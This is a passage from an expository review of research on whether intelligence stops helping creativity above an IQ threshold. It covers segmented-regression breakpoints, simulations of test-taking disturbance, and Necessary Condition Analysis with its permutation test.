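### Children in China and students in Russia and the Emirates

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, repeated the analysis with 568 Chinese schoolchildren aged 11 to 13. They measured intelligence with Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, and creativity with a version of the Torrance Test. They found breakpoints at an IQ of 109.2 for fluency and 116.8 for originality.

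Shi and colleagues then compared the correlations on either side of the breakpoint. For fluency, the correlation was 0.36 among the 373 children below it and 0.05 among the 195 above it. A straight line through the same data would give about 0.26 and 0.21, so range restriction explains only a small part of the drop. For originality, the correlation was 0.32 below the breakpoint and −0.09 above it. These are some of the clearest signs of flattening in the literature, but the evidence looks stronger than it is because Shi and colleagues report ordinary tests of the difference and no Davies test.

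The two breakpoints are also less independent than they seem. Children earned originality points for each rare answer, so those who gave more answers had more chances to earn them, and originality and fluency scores correlated at 0.83. Jauk and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging ratings. They also found a higher breakpoint for originality, but Shi and colleagues' originality score measured something closer to fluency.

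The findings on personality differ more. Among the Chinese children, openness strengthened the relation between intelligence and creativity below the breakpoint but not above it. Jauk and colleagues had instead tested whether openness predicts creativity by itself, and found that it did above the breakpoint. Even allowing for this difference in analysis, the two studies give no consistent account of what replaces intelligence as a predictor of creativity above the threshold.

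Shi and colleagues expected a lower threshold in China than in the West because they believed Chinese ideas of creativity place less weight on intelligence. Their breakpoints were below 120. But the fluency breakpoint among Jauk and colleagues' German speakers was 86, which is 23 points lower than the Chinese one. The comparison supports the cultural explanation only if one takes 120 as the Western threshold for every kind of score.

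Repeykova, Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy (2025), in *Unravelling the tapestry*, compared 53 students at a university in Russia with 53 at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They used a nonverbal intelligence test and a creativity index that combined fluency, originality, flexibility and elaboration. The breakpoint was 128 in the Russian sample and 100 in the Emirati one.

The apparently large cultural difference between these figures is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 100 to 156 for the Russians and from 76 to 124 for the Emiratis. A breakpoint anywhere from 100 to 124 is compatible with both. Only nine Russian students were above their group's breakpoint, and four Emirati students were below theirs. Repeykova and colleagues say that their samples were too small for such a complex analysis and urge caution.

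Their combined sample shows how pooling two groups can produce a misleading bend. Across all 106 students, the breakpoint was 116, and above it creativity fell as intelligence rose (a correlation of −0.34). The Emirati students scored much higher on intelligence than the Russian students (134 on average, against 113) and much lower on creativity, and they made up 45 of the 71 students above the breakpoint. Within each country, the correlation was weakly positive and not significant. Much of the decline probably arose because the students were increasingly Emirati at higher intelligence scores, rather than because high intelligence harms creativity.

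### The Hong Kong study of 9,358 students

In June 2026, Chiang and colleagues published by far the largest of these analyses, covering 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 who had joined a university-run enrichment program in Hong Kong between 2020 and 2025. The students took Raven's matrices and listed uses for an everyday object. Chiang and colleagues counted only valid, non-repeated answers, so the study measured fluency but not originality.

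The average student had an IQ of about 120 and gave 11.6 answers. Fluency correlated only weakly with IQ (0.12) and more strongly with age (0.34). Different cohorts had also received different objects, such as a newspaper or a pen. Chiang and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, grade, gender and cohort before looking for a breakpoint.

A straight line fitted to the data gave 0.37 more answers for each additional 10 points of IQ. The best single breakpoint was at an IQ of 102. Each additional 10 points went with 1.03 more answers below that breakpoint and 0.28 more above it. With the breakpoint fixed at 120 instead, the increase per 10 points fell from 0.48 answers below it to 0.25 above it, but the change was not significant (p = 0.11).

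This sample was well suited to testing whether intelligence stops helping with fluency at 120, because about half the students scored on each side. The data are much sparser around the breakpoint at 102. If scores followed a bell curve with this sample's mean and standard deviation, about 10 percent of students, or some 950, would score below 102.

Scores in this enrichment program went down to 40, and some of the lowest may come from children who misunderstood the matrices or didn't try. These children would probably also list few uses for a newspaper, which would make the slope steep at the bottom whatever the relation between intelligence and creativity. Chiang and colleagues' data cannot show whether this happened.

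#### How much better the bent line fits

To choose between the models, Chiang and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. A line with a breakpoint always fits at least as well as a straight one because it is more flexible. BIC therefore weighs the quality of the fit against the number of quantities that a model has to estimate from the data:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of estimated quantities, n is the number of people, and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the model fits the data better. A lower BIC is better. With 9,358 students, ln(n) is 9.14, so an additional quantity lowers the BIC only if it reduces −2 ln(L) by more than 9.14.

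| Model | BIC | Difference from straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33,636.25 | – |
| Break at 102 | 33,634.06 | 2.19 better |
| Breaks at 97 and 102 | 33,640.63 | 4.38 worse |
| Break at 120 | 33,642.95 | 6.70 worse |

A difference of 2.19 is small. It corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of the break, if both models seemed equally likely beforehand. Chiang and colleagues reserve the phrase "strong evidence" for differences of more than 6 to 10 points.

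Even this narrow lead depends on how the quantities in each model are counted. Chiang and colleagues also report AIC, a similar index with a penalty of 2 points per quantity instead of 9.14, so the two indexes differ by 7.14 points for every quantity in a model. They differ by 28.58 points for the straight line and 35.72 for the line with a break at 102, which means that the first model was counted as having four quantities and the second as having five. The fifth is the change in slope, so the count omits the location of the break, although the search estimated it from the same data. Including it would add another 9.14 points and put the straight line ahead by about 7. The break at 102 would also lose its advantage over the break at 120, whose location Chiang and colleagues had fixed in advance.

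They also ran a test much like the Davies test. They generated 99 artificial data sets in which the slope never changed, searched each for its most extreme apparent break, and compared these breaks with the one in the real data. None was as extreme as the real one, which gives a p value of (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.010, the lowest possible with 99 artificial data sets. A true p value of up to about 0.03 would still be compatible with this result. So the relation is probably not perfectly straight, but the departure is slight. The change in slope at 102 accounts for about 0.15 percent of the variation in fluency that the other variables leave unexplained.

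Chiang and colleagues then drew new samples at random from their own students 300 times, and 95 percent of the breakpoints fell between 97 and 104. The lower end of this narrow interval may reflect the limits of the search, which covered only the 5th to 95th percentiles of IQ. In a bell curve like theirs, the 5th percentile is at about 97.

Smooth curves also fitted the data, flattening gradually from an IQ of about 100 to 105. Chiang and colleagues regard this as confirmation of the breakpoint. It supports some flattening, but a gradual curve is an alternative to a break and gives no reason to think anything special happens at an IQ of 102.

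Fluency keeps rising above an IQ of 102. The slope there is small but clearly positive, and it predicts about one more answer at an IQ of 140 than at 102. This fits the weak form of the threshold hypothesis and contradicts the strong one. Chiang and colleagues also conclude that intelligence seems to be necessary but not sufficient for creative potential, but a bend in the line does not imply that.

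#### Breakpoints at different ages

When Chiang and colleagues divided the students by age, the breakpoint was lower in each older group. It was 110 for the 2,745 children under 10, 102 for those aged 10 to 13, 100 for those aged 14 to 16, and 95 for the 394 students aged 17 to 20.

One possible explanation is that IQ is relative to age. A 9-year-old with an IQ of 110 generally can't solve as many problems as an 18-year-old with an IQ of 100. If listing uses for a pen requires a fixed amount of reasoning ability, older students would reach that amount at a lower IQ, and the breakpoint would fall with age, as it does here.

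However, the age pattern needs to be replicated before researchers can rely on it much. If IQs in the oldest group were distributed as in the whole sample, only about 15 people in that group scored below 95. Mourgues and colleagues (2016), as summarized by Shi and colleagues, also found a different pattern in a study of 4,368 Saudi students. The breakpoints were almost identical in grades 6 to 8 (108.8) and grades 9 to 11 (108.4), and there was none among younger children.

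### What a moving breakpoint means

The table below lists the main results and the number of people on the less populated side of each breakpoint. Numbers marked "about" assume that IQ follows a bell curve in the sample.

| Study | Participants | Score | Breakpoint | Fewer people on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jauk and colleagues | 297 adults | Fluency | 86 | About 22 below |
| | | Two best ideas | 104 | About 120 below |
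| | | All ideas | 120 (not significant) | 60 above |
| Shi and colleagues | 568 Chinese children | Fluency | 109 | 195 above |
| | | Originality | 117 | 82 above |
| Repeykova and colleagues | 53 Russian students | Combined index | 128 | 9 above |
| | 53 Emirati students | Combined index | 100 | 4 below |
| Chiang and colleagues | 9,358 Hong Kong students | Fluency | 102 | About 950 below |

The most consistent pattern is that originality has a higher breakpoint than fluency in both studies that measured the two separately. If that holds up, no single IQ is "enough" for creativity. How much intelligence helps, and up to what level, would depend on the task.

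Differences between scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because the breakpoint for fluency alone ranges from 86 to 109. The samples also differ in age, language and tests, any of which might matter, and most of the breakpoints are imprecise. *Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?* (Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) found no significant breakpoint among 854 children, even though 238 of them had IQs above 130. Weiss and colleagues found none in two further samples, and simulations in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* suggest that the method can find breakpoints that aren't real.

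A breakpoint can also move when the underlying relation stays the same. Suppose creativity rises with IQ along a smooth curve that flattens at a steady rate. If a sample is spread evenly between IQs of 70 and 130, two straight lines fit best when they join in the middle, at 100. In a sample spread evenly between 90 and 150, they fit best when they join at 120. Neither number has any psychological significance. An estimate from one group may therefore not apply to another. The studies in the table don't follow this pattern neatly, since the Hong Kong students had the highest mean IQ of the three larger samples but a fairly low breakpoint.

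The original hypothesis made the risky prediction that intelligence should matter less above an IQ of 120. Chiang and colleagues found no support for this prediction for fluency in their large sample, and the one breakpoint that Jauk and colleagues found at 120 failed the Davies test. If researchers count a breakpoint anywhere between 86 and 128 as support, they are testing the much weaker claim that the slope falls somewhere in a range that includes most of the population. A slight curve would be enough to make that claim true.

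## Whether the breakpoint is real

A line that flattens in the data may not reflect a real relationship between intelligence and creativity. Researchers have only test scores, and some participants score poorly because they are ill, bored or confused by the instructions. In *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, Kimmo Sorjonen, Michael Ingre and Bo Melin used simulations to show that such participants can create an apparent threshold between two unrelated abilities.

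They became suspicious when they noticed that a few participants in Jauk and colleagues' published plots had measured IQs of about 60. Those participants had answered a newspaper notice or a university mailing list, which people with an intellectual disability seemed unlikely to do. But someone who came only for the money and made no effort on either test would get similarly low scores on both.

### How a lack of effort can produce a threshold

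The simulation has five steps:

1. Give each simulated person a true IQ, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.
2. Give each person a true creativity score on the same scale. Its correlation with true IQ can be anything from 0 to 1, but the relation is a straight line.
3. Give each person a disturbance score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that nothing interferes with the person's performance and lower values mean more interference.
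4. Multiply both true scores by the disturbance score. The results are the test scores a researcher would see.
5. Search these test scores for a breakpoint with segmented regression.

Sorjonen and colleagues counted a result as support for the threshold hypothesis if the breakpoint was significant, the correlation below it was positive and significant, and the correlation above it was significantly lower. They ran 6,000 simulations with samples of 100 to 6,400 people and three distributions of disturbance.

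Without disturbance, fewer than 5 percent of simulated samples of 6,400 met all three criteria. With disturbance, false thresholds became much more common, especially when the true correlation was weak and the sample was large. A large sample reduces errors due to chance, but it also makes researchers more likely to detect a bend that the disturbance has put into the scores.

In one example, 400 people have an average true IQ of 120. Disturbances lower most people's scores only mildly. The median person loses about 7 percent of each score, but about 16 people should lose more than 30 percent.

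| | True scores | Test scores after disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the whole group | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Breakpoint (IQ) | 163, not significant | 120, significant |
| Correlation below the breakpoint | – | 0.32 |
| Correlation above the breakpoint | – | −0.09 |

In Sorjonen and colleagues' example, the test scores match the traditional hypothesis, including the breakpoint at an IQ of 120, even though true intelligence and true creativity are unrelated. The number 120 means little, since it depends on the average IQ they chose.

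Suppose two people each lose 30 percent of both scores. Eva's true IQ and true creativity score are both 150, so she scores 105 on both tests and lands among the many people in the middle of the plot. Finn's true scores are both 100, so he scores 70 on both and lands far out in the lower left corner. People like Finn form a tail in which low IQ scores go with low creativity scores, and this tail produces the correlation below the breakpoint. The people who remain at the top have mostly lost little or nothing, so their two scores are as unrelated as the true abilities.

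The pattern is lopsided because disturbance in this model only lowers scores. A high score requires high ability and a lack of disturbance, while a low score can come from either low ability or disturbance. In the example, the usual checks on a regression model showed no problem, because the errors followed a bell curve and averaged close to zero at every level of predicted creativity.

### How strong the disturbance would have to be

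The simulation shows what could happen, but nobody knows how much disturbance real studies contain. Sorjonen and colleagues think it realistic that most people score close to their true level and a few score well below it. They say many other distributions are possible and invite anyone who knows the right one to put it into their script.

The correlation that disturbance creates gives a rough idea of whether the amount in the example is plausible. If two unrelated abilities both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the correlation between the disturbed scores is:

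r = V / (V + W)

V is the variation that the shared disturbance causes in both scores. It equals the squared mean times the variance of the disturbance score, which is 100² × 0.0082, or 82. W is the variation that comes from each ability separately. It equals the variance of the ability times the average squared disturbance score, which is 15² × 0.82, or 184. The correlation is V / (V + W), which is 82 / 266, or 0.31.

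This is more than the correlation of 0.25 that Gerwig and colleagues estimated between real tests of intelligence and divergent thinking. If disturbance were usually this strong, removing it would leave no positive relation between the two. Most studies therefore probably contain less disturbance, although this calculation, like the simulation, treats IQ as if it had a true zero, which it doesn't.

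The effect also shrinks quickly when disturbance is milder. In the peer reviews PeerJ published with the article, the editor asked about a distribution in which the average person loses 1 percent of each score instead of 10. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.004, too small to matter.

One reviewer also pointed out that a few IQs near 60 are normal in a sample of 300 and could even be a sign of good sampling. A bell curve predicts about one person below 60 if the sample represents the general population. The editor thought it more plausible that each test has its own disturbance, even if the two are related. A headache that lasts through both tests lowers both scores, but a misunderstanding that affects only one test weakens the correlation. Sorjonen and colleagues accepted this as a limitation.

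Some findings from real studies fit disturbance. Jauk and colleagues found breakpoints for divergent thinking but none for creative achievement. Sorjonen and colleagues point out that a tired person will probably list fewer uses for a hairdryer but can still report having published a book. Disturbance may also explain the bend at 102 in Chiang and colleagues' Hong Kong data, which lies near the lower end of their sample.

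However, disturbance alone doesn't easily explain why Jauk and colleagues found breakpoints at 86, 104 and 120 for three scores. All three scores came from the same answers, so any lack of effort was the same for each. Either the scores differ in how sensitive they are to effort, or something else, possibly chance, moved the breakpoint.

### Two samples without a bend

Weiss and colleagues looked for a threshold in two existing data sets. The first came from 456 Austrians aged 13 to 20, who took verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning tests and listed unusual uses for an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe. The second came from 438 adults aged 18 to 49, who took verbal and figural intelligence tests and six creativity tests, such as inventing nicknames and combining objects. The correlation between intelligence and creativity was 0.19 in the first sample and 0.27 in the second.

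Weiss and colleagues first fitted a straight line and used the Breusch–Pagan test to check whether the scatter around it changed along its length. They found no significant change in either sample (p = 0.42 and p = 0.28) and concluded that a threshold was very unlikely. But a line can bend while the scatter around it stays constant, as in the bend column of the earlier table. Constant scatter is better evidence against Guilford's triangle, in which creativity scores spread out as IQ rises.

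They next used segmented regression with the Davies test and found no significant change of slope in either sample. They also found none when they scored the first sample for originality instead of fluency.

The third method, local structural equation modeling, starts from a factor model like the one Holling and Kuhn used. The researcher fits the model at different levels of intelligence instead of dividing people into two groups. At each level, people count for less the further their intelligence scores are from it. Weiss and colleagues did this at seven levels, from 1.5 standard deviations below the mean to 1.5 above it. They found no systematic change across levels in how much people varied in creativity or in how closely each task was tied to it.

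This method is more flexible than Holling and Kuhn's analysis but has the same weakness, because the tasks could correlate with one another in the same way at every level even if average creativity stopped rising. The highest of the seven levels is also only slightly above the supposed threshold of z = 1.33. Of the three methods, only segmented regression tests directly for a breakpoint.

#### What 47 and 43 people can show

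Only 47 people in the first sample and 43 in the second scored above z = 1.33. Weiss and colleagues still thought low statistical power was unlikely to have distorted their results, because the full samples were fairly large.

For a threshold at 120, this confidence isn't justified. Suppose creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of 120 (z = 1.33) and then stays flat, intelligence follows a bell curve, and the overall correlations match those Weiss and colleagues found. An ordinary test for a change of slope at exactly that point would detect it about 11 percent of the time in the first sample and 17 percent in the second. The Davies test would usually do worse because it has to allow for breakpoints elsewhere. If the plateau began at average intelligence instead, the ordinary test would detect it about 70 and 95 percent of the time. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that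 creativity doesn't stop rising at an IQ of about 100, but very weak evidence about whether it stops at 120.

It also doesn't contradict the much larger Hong Kong study. Chiang and colleagues found a change of slope at 102, but it is so slight that a sample of 450 would miss it nearly nine times out of ten. Sample size may explain another difference too. They found significantly uneven scatter (p = 0.005), but with 9,358 students even a trivial departure from even scatter can be statistically significant.

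Sample size doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, though. Shi and colleagues found a pronounced bend with only 568 children, while Dechaume and colleagues found no significant one for total IQ in a larger sample with plenty of high scorers. But the correlations Dechaume and colleagues report are between creativity and only two parts of the IQ test, verbal comprehension and processing speed. If total IQ had little relation to creativity to begin with, that relation could not weaken much above a threshold.

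The Hong Kong data are more informative about an IQ threshold of 120 than Weiss and colleagues' own data, because so many of the Hong Kong students scored above 120. The Hong Kong results support Weiss and colleagues' rejection of the traditional threshold, at least for fluency, but not their broader conclusion that the relation between intelligence and creativity is linear throughout.

### The freedom to choose a cutoff

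Weiss and colleagues found almost as many different thresholds as studies in the literature. They blame much of this on the choices researchers can make in their analysis. For example, four possible cutoffs, three creativity scores and two ways of handling outliers make 24 possible analyses, and a reader who sees only one that worked can't tell how many others failed.

Outliers matter more here than in many other fields because a few unusual people can create a bend or hide one. Weiss and colleagues removed 6 people from one sample and 12 from the other because they had extreme combinations of scores. Shi and colleagues dropped any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Chiang and colleagues argued against routine trimming because highly creative outliers are often the people a creativity researcher wants to study, and because removing them could make a curved relation look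 straight. Each policy is defensible, but removing outliers may also remove participants who didn't try, so the choice of policy can affect whether a threshold appears.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a threshold. Some require the correlation above the cutoff to be nonsignificant, while others require only that it be lower than the correlation below it. Gerwig and colleagues describe inconsistent criteria as a problem in several studies. Researchers can also choose which subscores to compare. According to Shi and colleagues, Guignard and colleagues (2016) compared 338 gifted children with 220 others and found a threshold effect only when they related one kind of creative thinking to two parts of an intelligence test. The more pairs of subscores a researcher examines, the more likely one is to show a drop in correlation by chance.

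Researchers who use segmented regression don't choose the cutoff, but they still make the other choices. Adding conditions to the hypothesis adds more choices. Weiss and colleagues make this criticism of *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement*, which argues that the relation also depends on personality traits such as openness.

Expectations may also contribute to reports of a threshold. Researchers who don't find one may suspect that their sample was too small or their tests were poor, and keep looking. Those who do find one have less reason to look for flaws, even though their studies often have the same ones. Weiss and colleagues call the search for a threshold "a wild goose chase" and recommend abandoning the idea unless someone offers a convincing theory and demonstrates a threshold rigorously.

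### Why a threshold might exist

Segmented regression is most useful when researchers already have a reason to expect a break. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a critical level of stress that leads to preterm birth. Researchers have suggested several reasons why more intelligence might stop helping creativity.

#### Abilities that become less correlated

The best candidate explanation for a breakpoint that Weiss and colleagues discuss is Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which holds that mental abilities correlate less strongly among more able people. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* attributes this to general intelligence contributing less to these people's particular abilities, such as working memory. If divergent thinking is one of these abilities, it should also be less closely tied to intelligence among very intelligent people.

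Ability tests correlate less strongly among high scorers, but the effect appears to be modest. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who took eight ability tests. Researchers divided the children by their verbal reasoning scores. A single common component accounted for 43.6 percent of the variation in the other seven tests among the low scorers and 36.2 percent among the high scorers. If all seven tests were equally correlated, their correlation would have fallen from 0.34 to 0.26. The same proportional drop would take a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and creativity down to 0.19, far from the zero that the strong form of the threshold hypothesis predicts.

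It is also uncertain how general the law is. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The common component was larger in the less able half at every age, but the difference was mostly not significant after age 7.

The disturbance that creates false thresholds can also make scores appear to follow Spearman's law. Sorjonen and Melin simulated scores on 15 ability tests that did not follow the law, then multiplied them by a disturbance that was mild for most people and severe for a few. The scores met all three modern criteria for the law in 81 percent of these simulations, compared with none without the disturbance. Researchers therefore can't use Spearman's law to argue that the threshold doesn't come from disturbance unless they can rule out disturbance in the evidence for the law.

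Sorjonen and Melin also discuss a theory under which the "disturbance" would be real. Some people may have a lasting deficit in a general mental process that limits everything they do, while people without the deficit are limited by more specific processes. Their scores would look like those of tired or unmotivated participants, but the pattern would reflect ability and would return however hard everyone tried.

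#### Other limits on producing ideas

A related explanation is that more intelligence should help with a creativity task until something else holds the person back, such as knowledge, motivation or time. Someone looking for unusual uses for a brick has to search memory, keep the goal in mind, suppress the obvious answer of building a wall and judge whether a new idea is any good. Gerwig and colleagues review evidence that such tasks draw on reasoning, working memory and mental control. They also note that time may limit slow typists, who may think of more ideas than they can enter.

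A simple model shows what kind of curve this would produce. Suppose each person's reasoning would let them find a certain number of ideas, but each person also has a second limit, equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12 ideas. The number of ideas they give is the lower of the two.

| Ideas that reasoning allows | Ideas given, by other limit (8, 10, 12) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 8, 10, 10 | 9.3 |
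| 12 | 8, 10, 12 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 8, 10, 12 | 10.0 |

In this model, each person has a sharp limit, but the average flattens gradually because people reach their limits at different points. The gradual flattening resembles the smooth curves that Chiang and colleagues fitted to the Hong Kong data. The model can also allow for a higher breakpoint for originality than for fluency, if finding original ideas requires more reasoning before the other limits take effect. It explains the findings better than Spearman's law does, but it is so flexible that it could have explained many other findings too.

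#### Different strategies

Another possibility is that people at different levels of intelligence approach the task differently. Chiang and colleagues raise this idea to interpret a model with three breakpoints, in which each additional 10 IQ points went with 0.6 more answers below an IQ of 97, 2.9 more between 97 and 102, practically no change between 102 and 115, and 0.4 more above 115. They suggest that the steep rise and its sudden halt at 102 might mark a switch in how people use their reasoning.

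This is speculative, as Chiang and colleagues partly acknowledge. They say that the pattern resembles overfitting, in which a model describes noise. The model's BIC was also 12 points worse than that of the model with one breakpoint. The steep part is only five IQ points wide. If intelligence tests have a reliability of 0.79, as Gerwig and colleagues assumed, a typical IQ score is off by about 7 points, so many students in that band would belong outside it. Chiang and colleagues counted answers without recording how the students arrived at them, so their data contain no direct evidence of a switch.

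A difference in strategy wouldn't necessarily flatten the line either. One strategy for the brick task is to break the object into its parts and properties. Gerwig and colleagues expected intelligence to matter more when instructions tell participants to use such strategies. If highly intelligent people use them without being told, the slope could become steeper at the top.

#### No prediction of where the threshold lies

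None of these explanations predicts a threshold at 120 or any other IQ, so almost any breakpoint can look like a confirmation. Spearman's law describes a gradual change. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* tests it by adding the square of general intelligence to the model and looking for a negative coefficient, which produces a smooth curve without a breakpoint. If other limits cause the flattening, its location depends on where those limits lie for a particular task and group of people. If different strategies cause it, predicting the location would require independent evidence of when people switch.

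If the breakpoint appears because some other limit, such as a two-minute time limit, holds back the most able participants, then giving everyone eight minutes should let those participants score higher and move the breakpoint to a higher IQ. Gerwig and colleagues describe a study that compared roughly these two conditions. The overall correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was stronger when both tests had short time limits, because mental speed then helped on both. This result does not show whether the breakpoint moved, since the overall correlation can fall with more time even if the most able participants gain the most from it. A direct test would compare the slopes at high IQ under the two time limits.

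## Intelligence as a necessary condition for creativity

Guilford's claim that intelligence is almost a necessary condition for creativity could be true even if there is no threshold, because it doesn't require a bend in the line. It only requires the upper-left corner of the scatterplot, where people with low intelligence and high creativity would appear, to be nearly empty. Guilford judged that corner by eye. In 2016 Jan Dul of the Rotterdam School of Management published Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA), a method that measures how empty the corner is.

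### Measuring the empty corner

The researcher first looks for people who are more creative than everyone with a lower IQ. These people are the ceiling points. The researcher then joins them with a staircase or fits a straight line through them, and this ceiling separates the empty corner from the rest of the plot. The effect size is:

d = empty area above the ceiling / whole area of the plot

The whole area usually spans the lowest to the highest observed score on each test. *Necessity as a Function of Skewness* (Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin, 2017) gives Dul's benchmarks: an effect below 0.1 is small, 0.1 to 0.3 medium, 0.3 to 0.5 large, and above 0.5 very large.

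Suppose a sample has IQs from 70 to 145 and creativity scores from 0 to 10. The plot is 75 points wide and 10 points high, so its area is 750. The ceiling rises in a straight line from a creativity score of 4 at an IQ of 70 to 10 at an IQ of 120. The empty corner above the ceiling is a triangle 50 points wide and 6 points high, with an area of ½ × 50 × 6 = 150. The effect size is 150 / 750 = 0.20, which is medium.

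A researcher can also use the ceiling to find the lowest IQ at which a given creativity score appears possible. In this example the ceiling is 4 + 0.12 × (IQ − 70), so a score of 7 requires an IQ of 95 and a score of 10 requires an IQ of 120. Above 120, IQ no longer limits the best score a person can get. The average score could still rise there, so even a ceiling that reaches the maximum score at exactly 120 would not be evidence for the threshold hypothesis.

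### Studies that found an empty corner

Karwowski and colleagues applied necessary condition analysis (NCA) to eight studies with 12,255 participants. The studies used different tests of intelligence and creativity, but the results of all eight were consistent with intelligence being necessary but not sufficient for creativity. Karwowski and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the threshold hypothesis is mixed, while the evidence clearly supports necessity. The agreement across different tests makes it unlikely that the result depends on any one of them, but a flaw in NCA would affect all eight studies.

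Shi and colleagues used NCA on the same 568 Chinese children in whom they had found breakpoints. *Intelligence in childhood and creative achievements in middle-age* (Karwowski, Kaufman and colleagues, 2017) used it on data from the Warsaw Study, which tested children's intelligence at age 11 or 13 and asked them at 52 about their creative achievements. Correlations and segmented regression had given ambiguous results in the Warsaw data. The table gives the effects for a straight ceiling line.

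| Study | Participants | Creativity measure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 568 | Fluency | 0.235 |
| | | Originality | 0.259 |
| Warsaw Study, IQ at 11 | 1,594 | Achievement at 52 | 0.21 |
| Warsaw Study, IQ at 13 | 255 | Achievement at 52 | 0.30 |

Dechaume and colleagues used both necessary condition analysis (NCA) and segmented regression in a study of 854 children. They distinguished divergent-exploratory tasks, which ask for many ideas, from convergent-integrative tasks, which ask the child to combine several elements into one original work, such as a story. Segmented regression showed no significant breakpoint for either kind of task, but NCA indicated that high scores on the convergent-integrative tasks required a minimum level of total IQ or of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). High scores on the divergent-exploratory tasks required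 a minimum processing speed.

If the plot is a triangle, one would expect an apparent minimum without a breakpoint. The details fit Guilford's claim less well, because it was about divergent production, but the minimum for total IQ appeared in the tasks that call for one integrated product. Speed may matter for the other tasks because a quick child can produce more ideas in the time available. Dechaume and colleagues also tested several abilities against several kinds of creativity, which increases the risk that some of the minimums arose by chance.

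The 238 children with IQs above 130 add little to a test of whether intelligence is necessary for creativity. That test needs many people with low IQs, because a counterexample would be a highly creative person with a low IQ.

### Skewed scores and single outliers

Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin suspected that the corner could be empty just because few people have low intelligence scores and few have high creativity scores. Suppose that 5 percent of people score low on intelligence, 1 percent score high on creative achievement, and the two are unrelated. One person in 2,000 would then have both. The corner would be empty in 88 percent of samples of 255 people and in 45 percent of samples of 1,594.

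They tested the idea on 245,000 simulated data sets in which the two variables were unrelated. The effect grew when the first variable was negatively skewed (with a long tail of low scores) and the second was positively skewed (with a long tail of high scores, as achievement scores have).

Sorjonen and colleagues then used the simulations to predict the effect in the Warsaw Study if childhood intelligence were unrelated to later achievement. The achievement scores had a skewness of 2.2, whereas a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0. Assuming the intelligence scores were symmetrical, they predicted an effect of 0.28 for the larger group, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.48, and the observed effect was 0.21. For the smaller group, they also predicted 0.28, and the observed effect was 0.30.

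So the Warsaw effects are no larger than two unrelated variables might produce. But the predictions are rough. The most skewed distributions in the simulation had a skewness of 1.47, so the prediction for 2.2 is an extrapolation. Calculating the chance effect from the Warsaw scores themselves would be better.

Weiss and colleagues also object that NCA is highly sensitive to outliers and takes no account of sampling error. Suppose one person with an IQ of 80 and a creativity score of 9 joins the sample in the earlier example. With a staircase ceiling, every combination below and to the right of that person now counts as possible, so the empty area shrinks from 150 to about 90 and the effect falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

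An outlier can also increase the effect. Suppose the new person has an IQ of 50 and a creativity score of 2, perhaps because they made no effort on either test. The plot now starts at 50, so its area is 950. The added strip is empty above a score of 2, which adds 20 × 8 = 160 to the empty area. The effect rises to 310 / 950, or 0.33, and becomes "large", although a person with low scores on both tests provides little evidence about whether an unintelligent person could be creative.

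Shi and colleagues excluded outliers, which is also risky because it could remove an exceptionally creative child with a low IQ. Such a child would be evidence against the claim that intelligence is necessary for creativity.

Sampling error tends to make the estimated effect too large. *Chapter 6 NCA's statistics*, from Dul's online book about the method, describes simulations in which the true effect was 0.18. Small samples overestimated it because they contained too few people close to the true ceiling, and the estimates approached 0.18 as the samples grew. Errors in the test scores usually make the estimate too small, since they push some people above the ceiling. The method assumes there are no such errors, which is unrealistic for tests of intelligence and creativity.

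### The permutation test

Dul, van der Laan and Kuik (2018), in *A Statistical Significance Test for Necessary Condition Analysis*, addressed the problem of chance and skewness with a permutation test. The researcher keeps everyone's IQ fixed and shuffles the creativity scores among them at random. This removes any connection between IQ and creativity but leaves both sets of scores as skewed as before. The researcher repeats the shuffle perhaps 10,000 times, calculating the effect each time. The p value is the proportion of shuffled data sets with an effect at least as large as the one in the real data.

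Three people have IQs of 80, 100 and 120 and creativity scores of 2, 5 and 9, in that order. There are six ways to assign the creativity scores to them. With a staircase ceiling, the real order gives an effect of 0.79, and the other five give 0.57, 0.50, 0.29, 0 and 0. Only the real order gives an effect that large, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. With three people, p can't be lower than that, so the result can never be significant.

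Dul and colleagues checked the test on 7,350 data sets generated in the same way as in the skewness simulation. The result was correctly non-significant in 95.1 percent of them, as expected for a test with a 5 percent false positive rate. The test therefore solves the problem that Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin identified, because a researcher who uses it is unlikely to conclude that one of two unrelated, skewed variables is necessary for the other.

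An outlier can enlarge the empty corner, and the permutation test doesn't correct for this because it uses the scores as given. It also can't identify a common cause. Good schooling, for example, might raise scores on both the intelligence and creativity tests and leave the corner nearly empty, even if creativity didn't require intelligence.

#### Related variables without a necessary condition

The greater problem is that the permutation test compares the data with what we would expect if intelligence and creativity were unrelated, and hundreds of correlations have already shown that they are related. If creativity rises linearly with intelligence, fewer people will be in the upper-left corner than after a random shuffle, so the test can be significant even when there is no ceiling.

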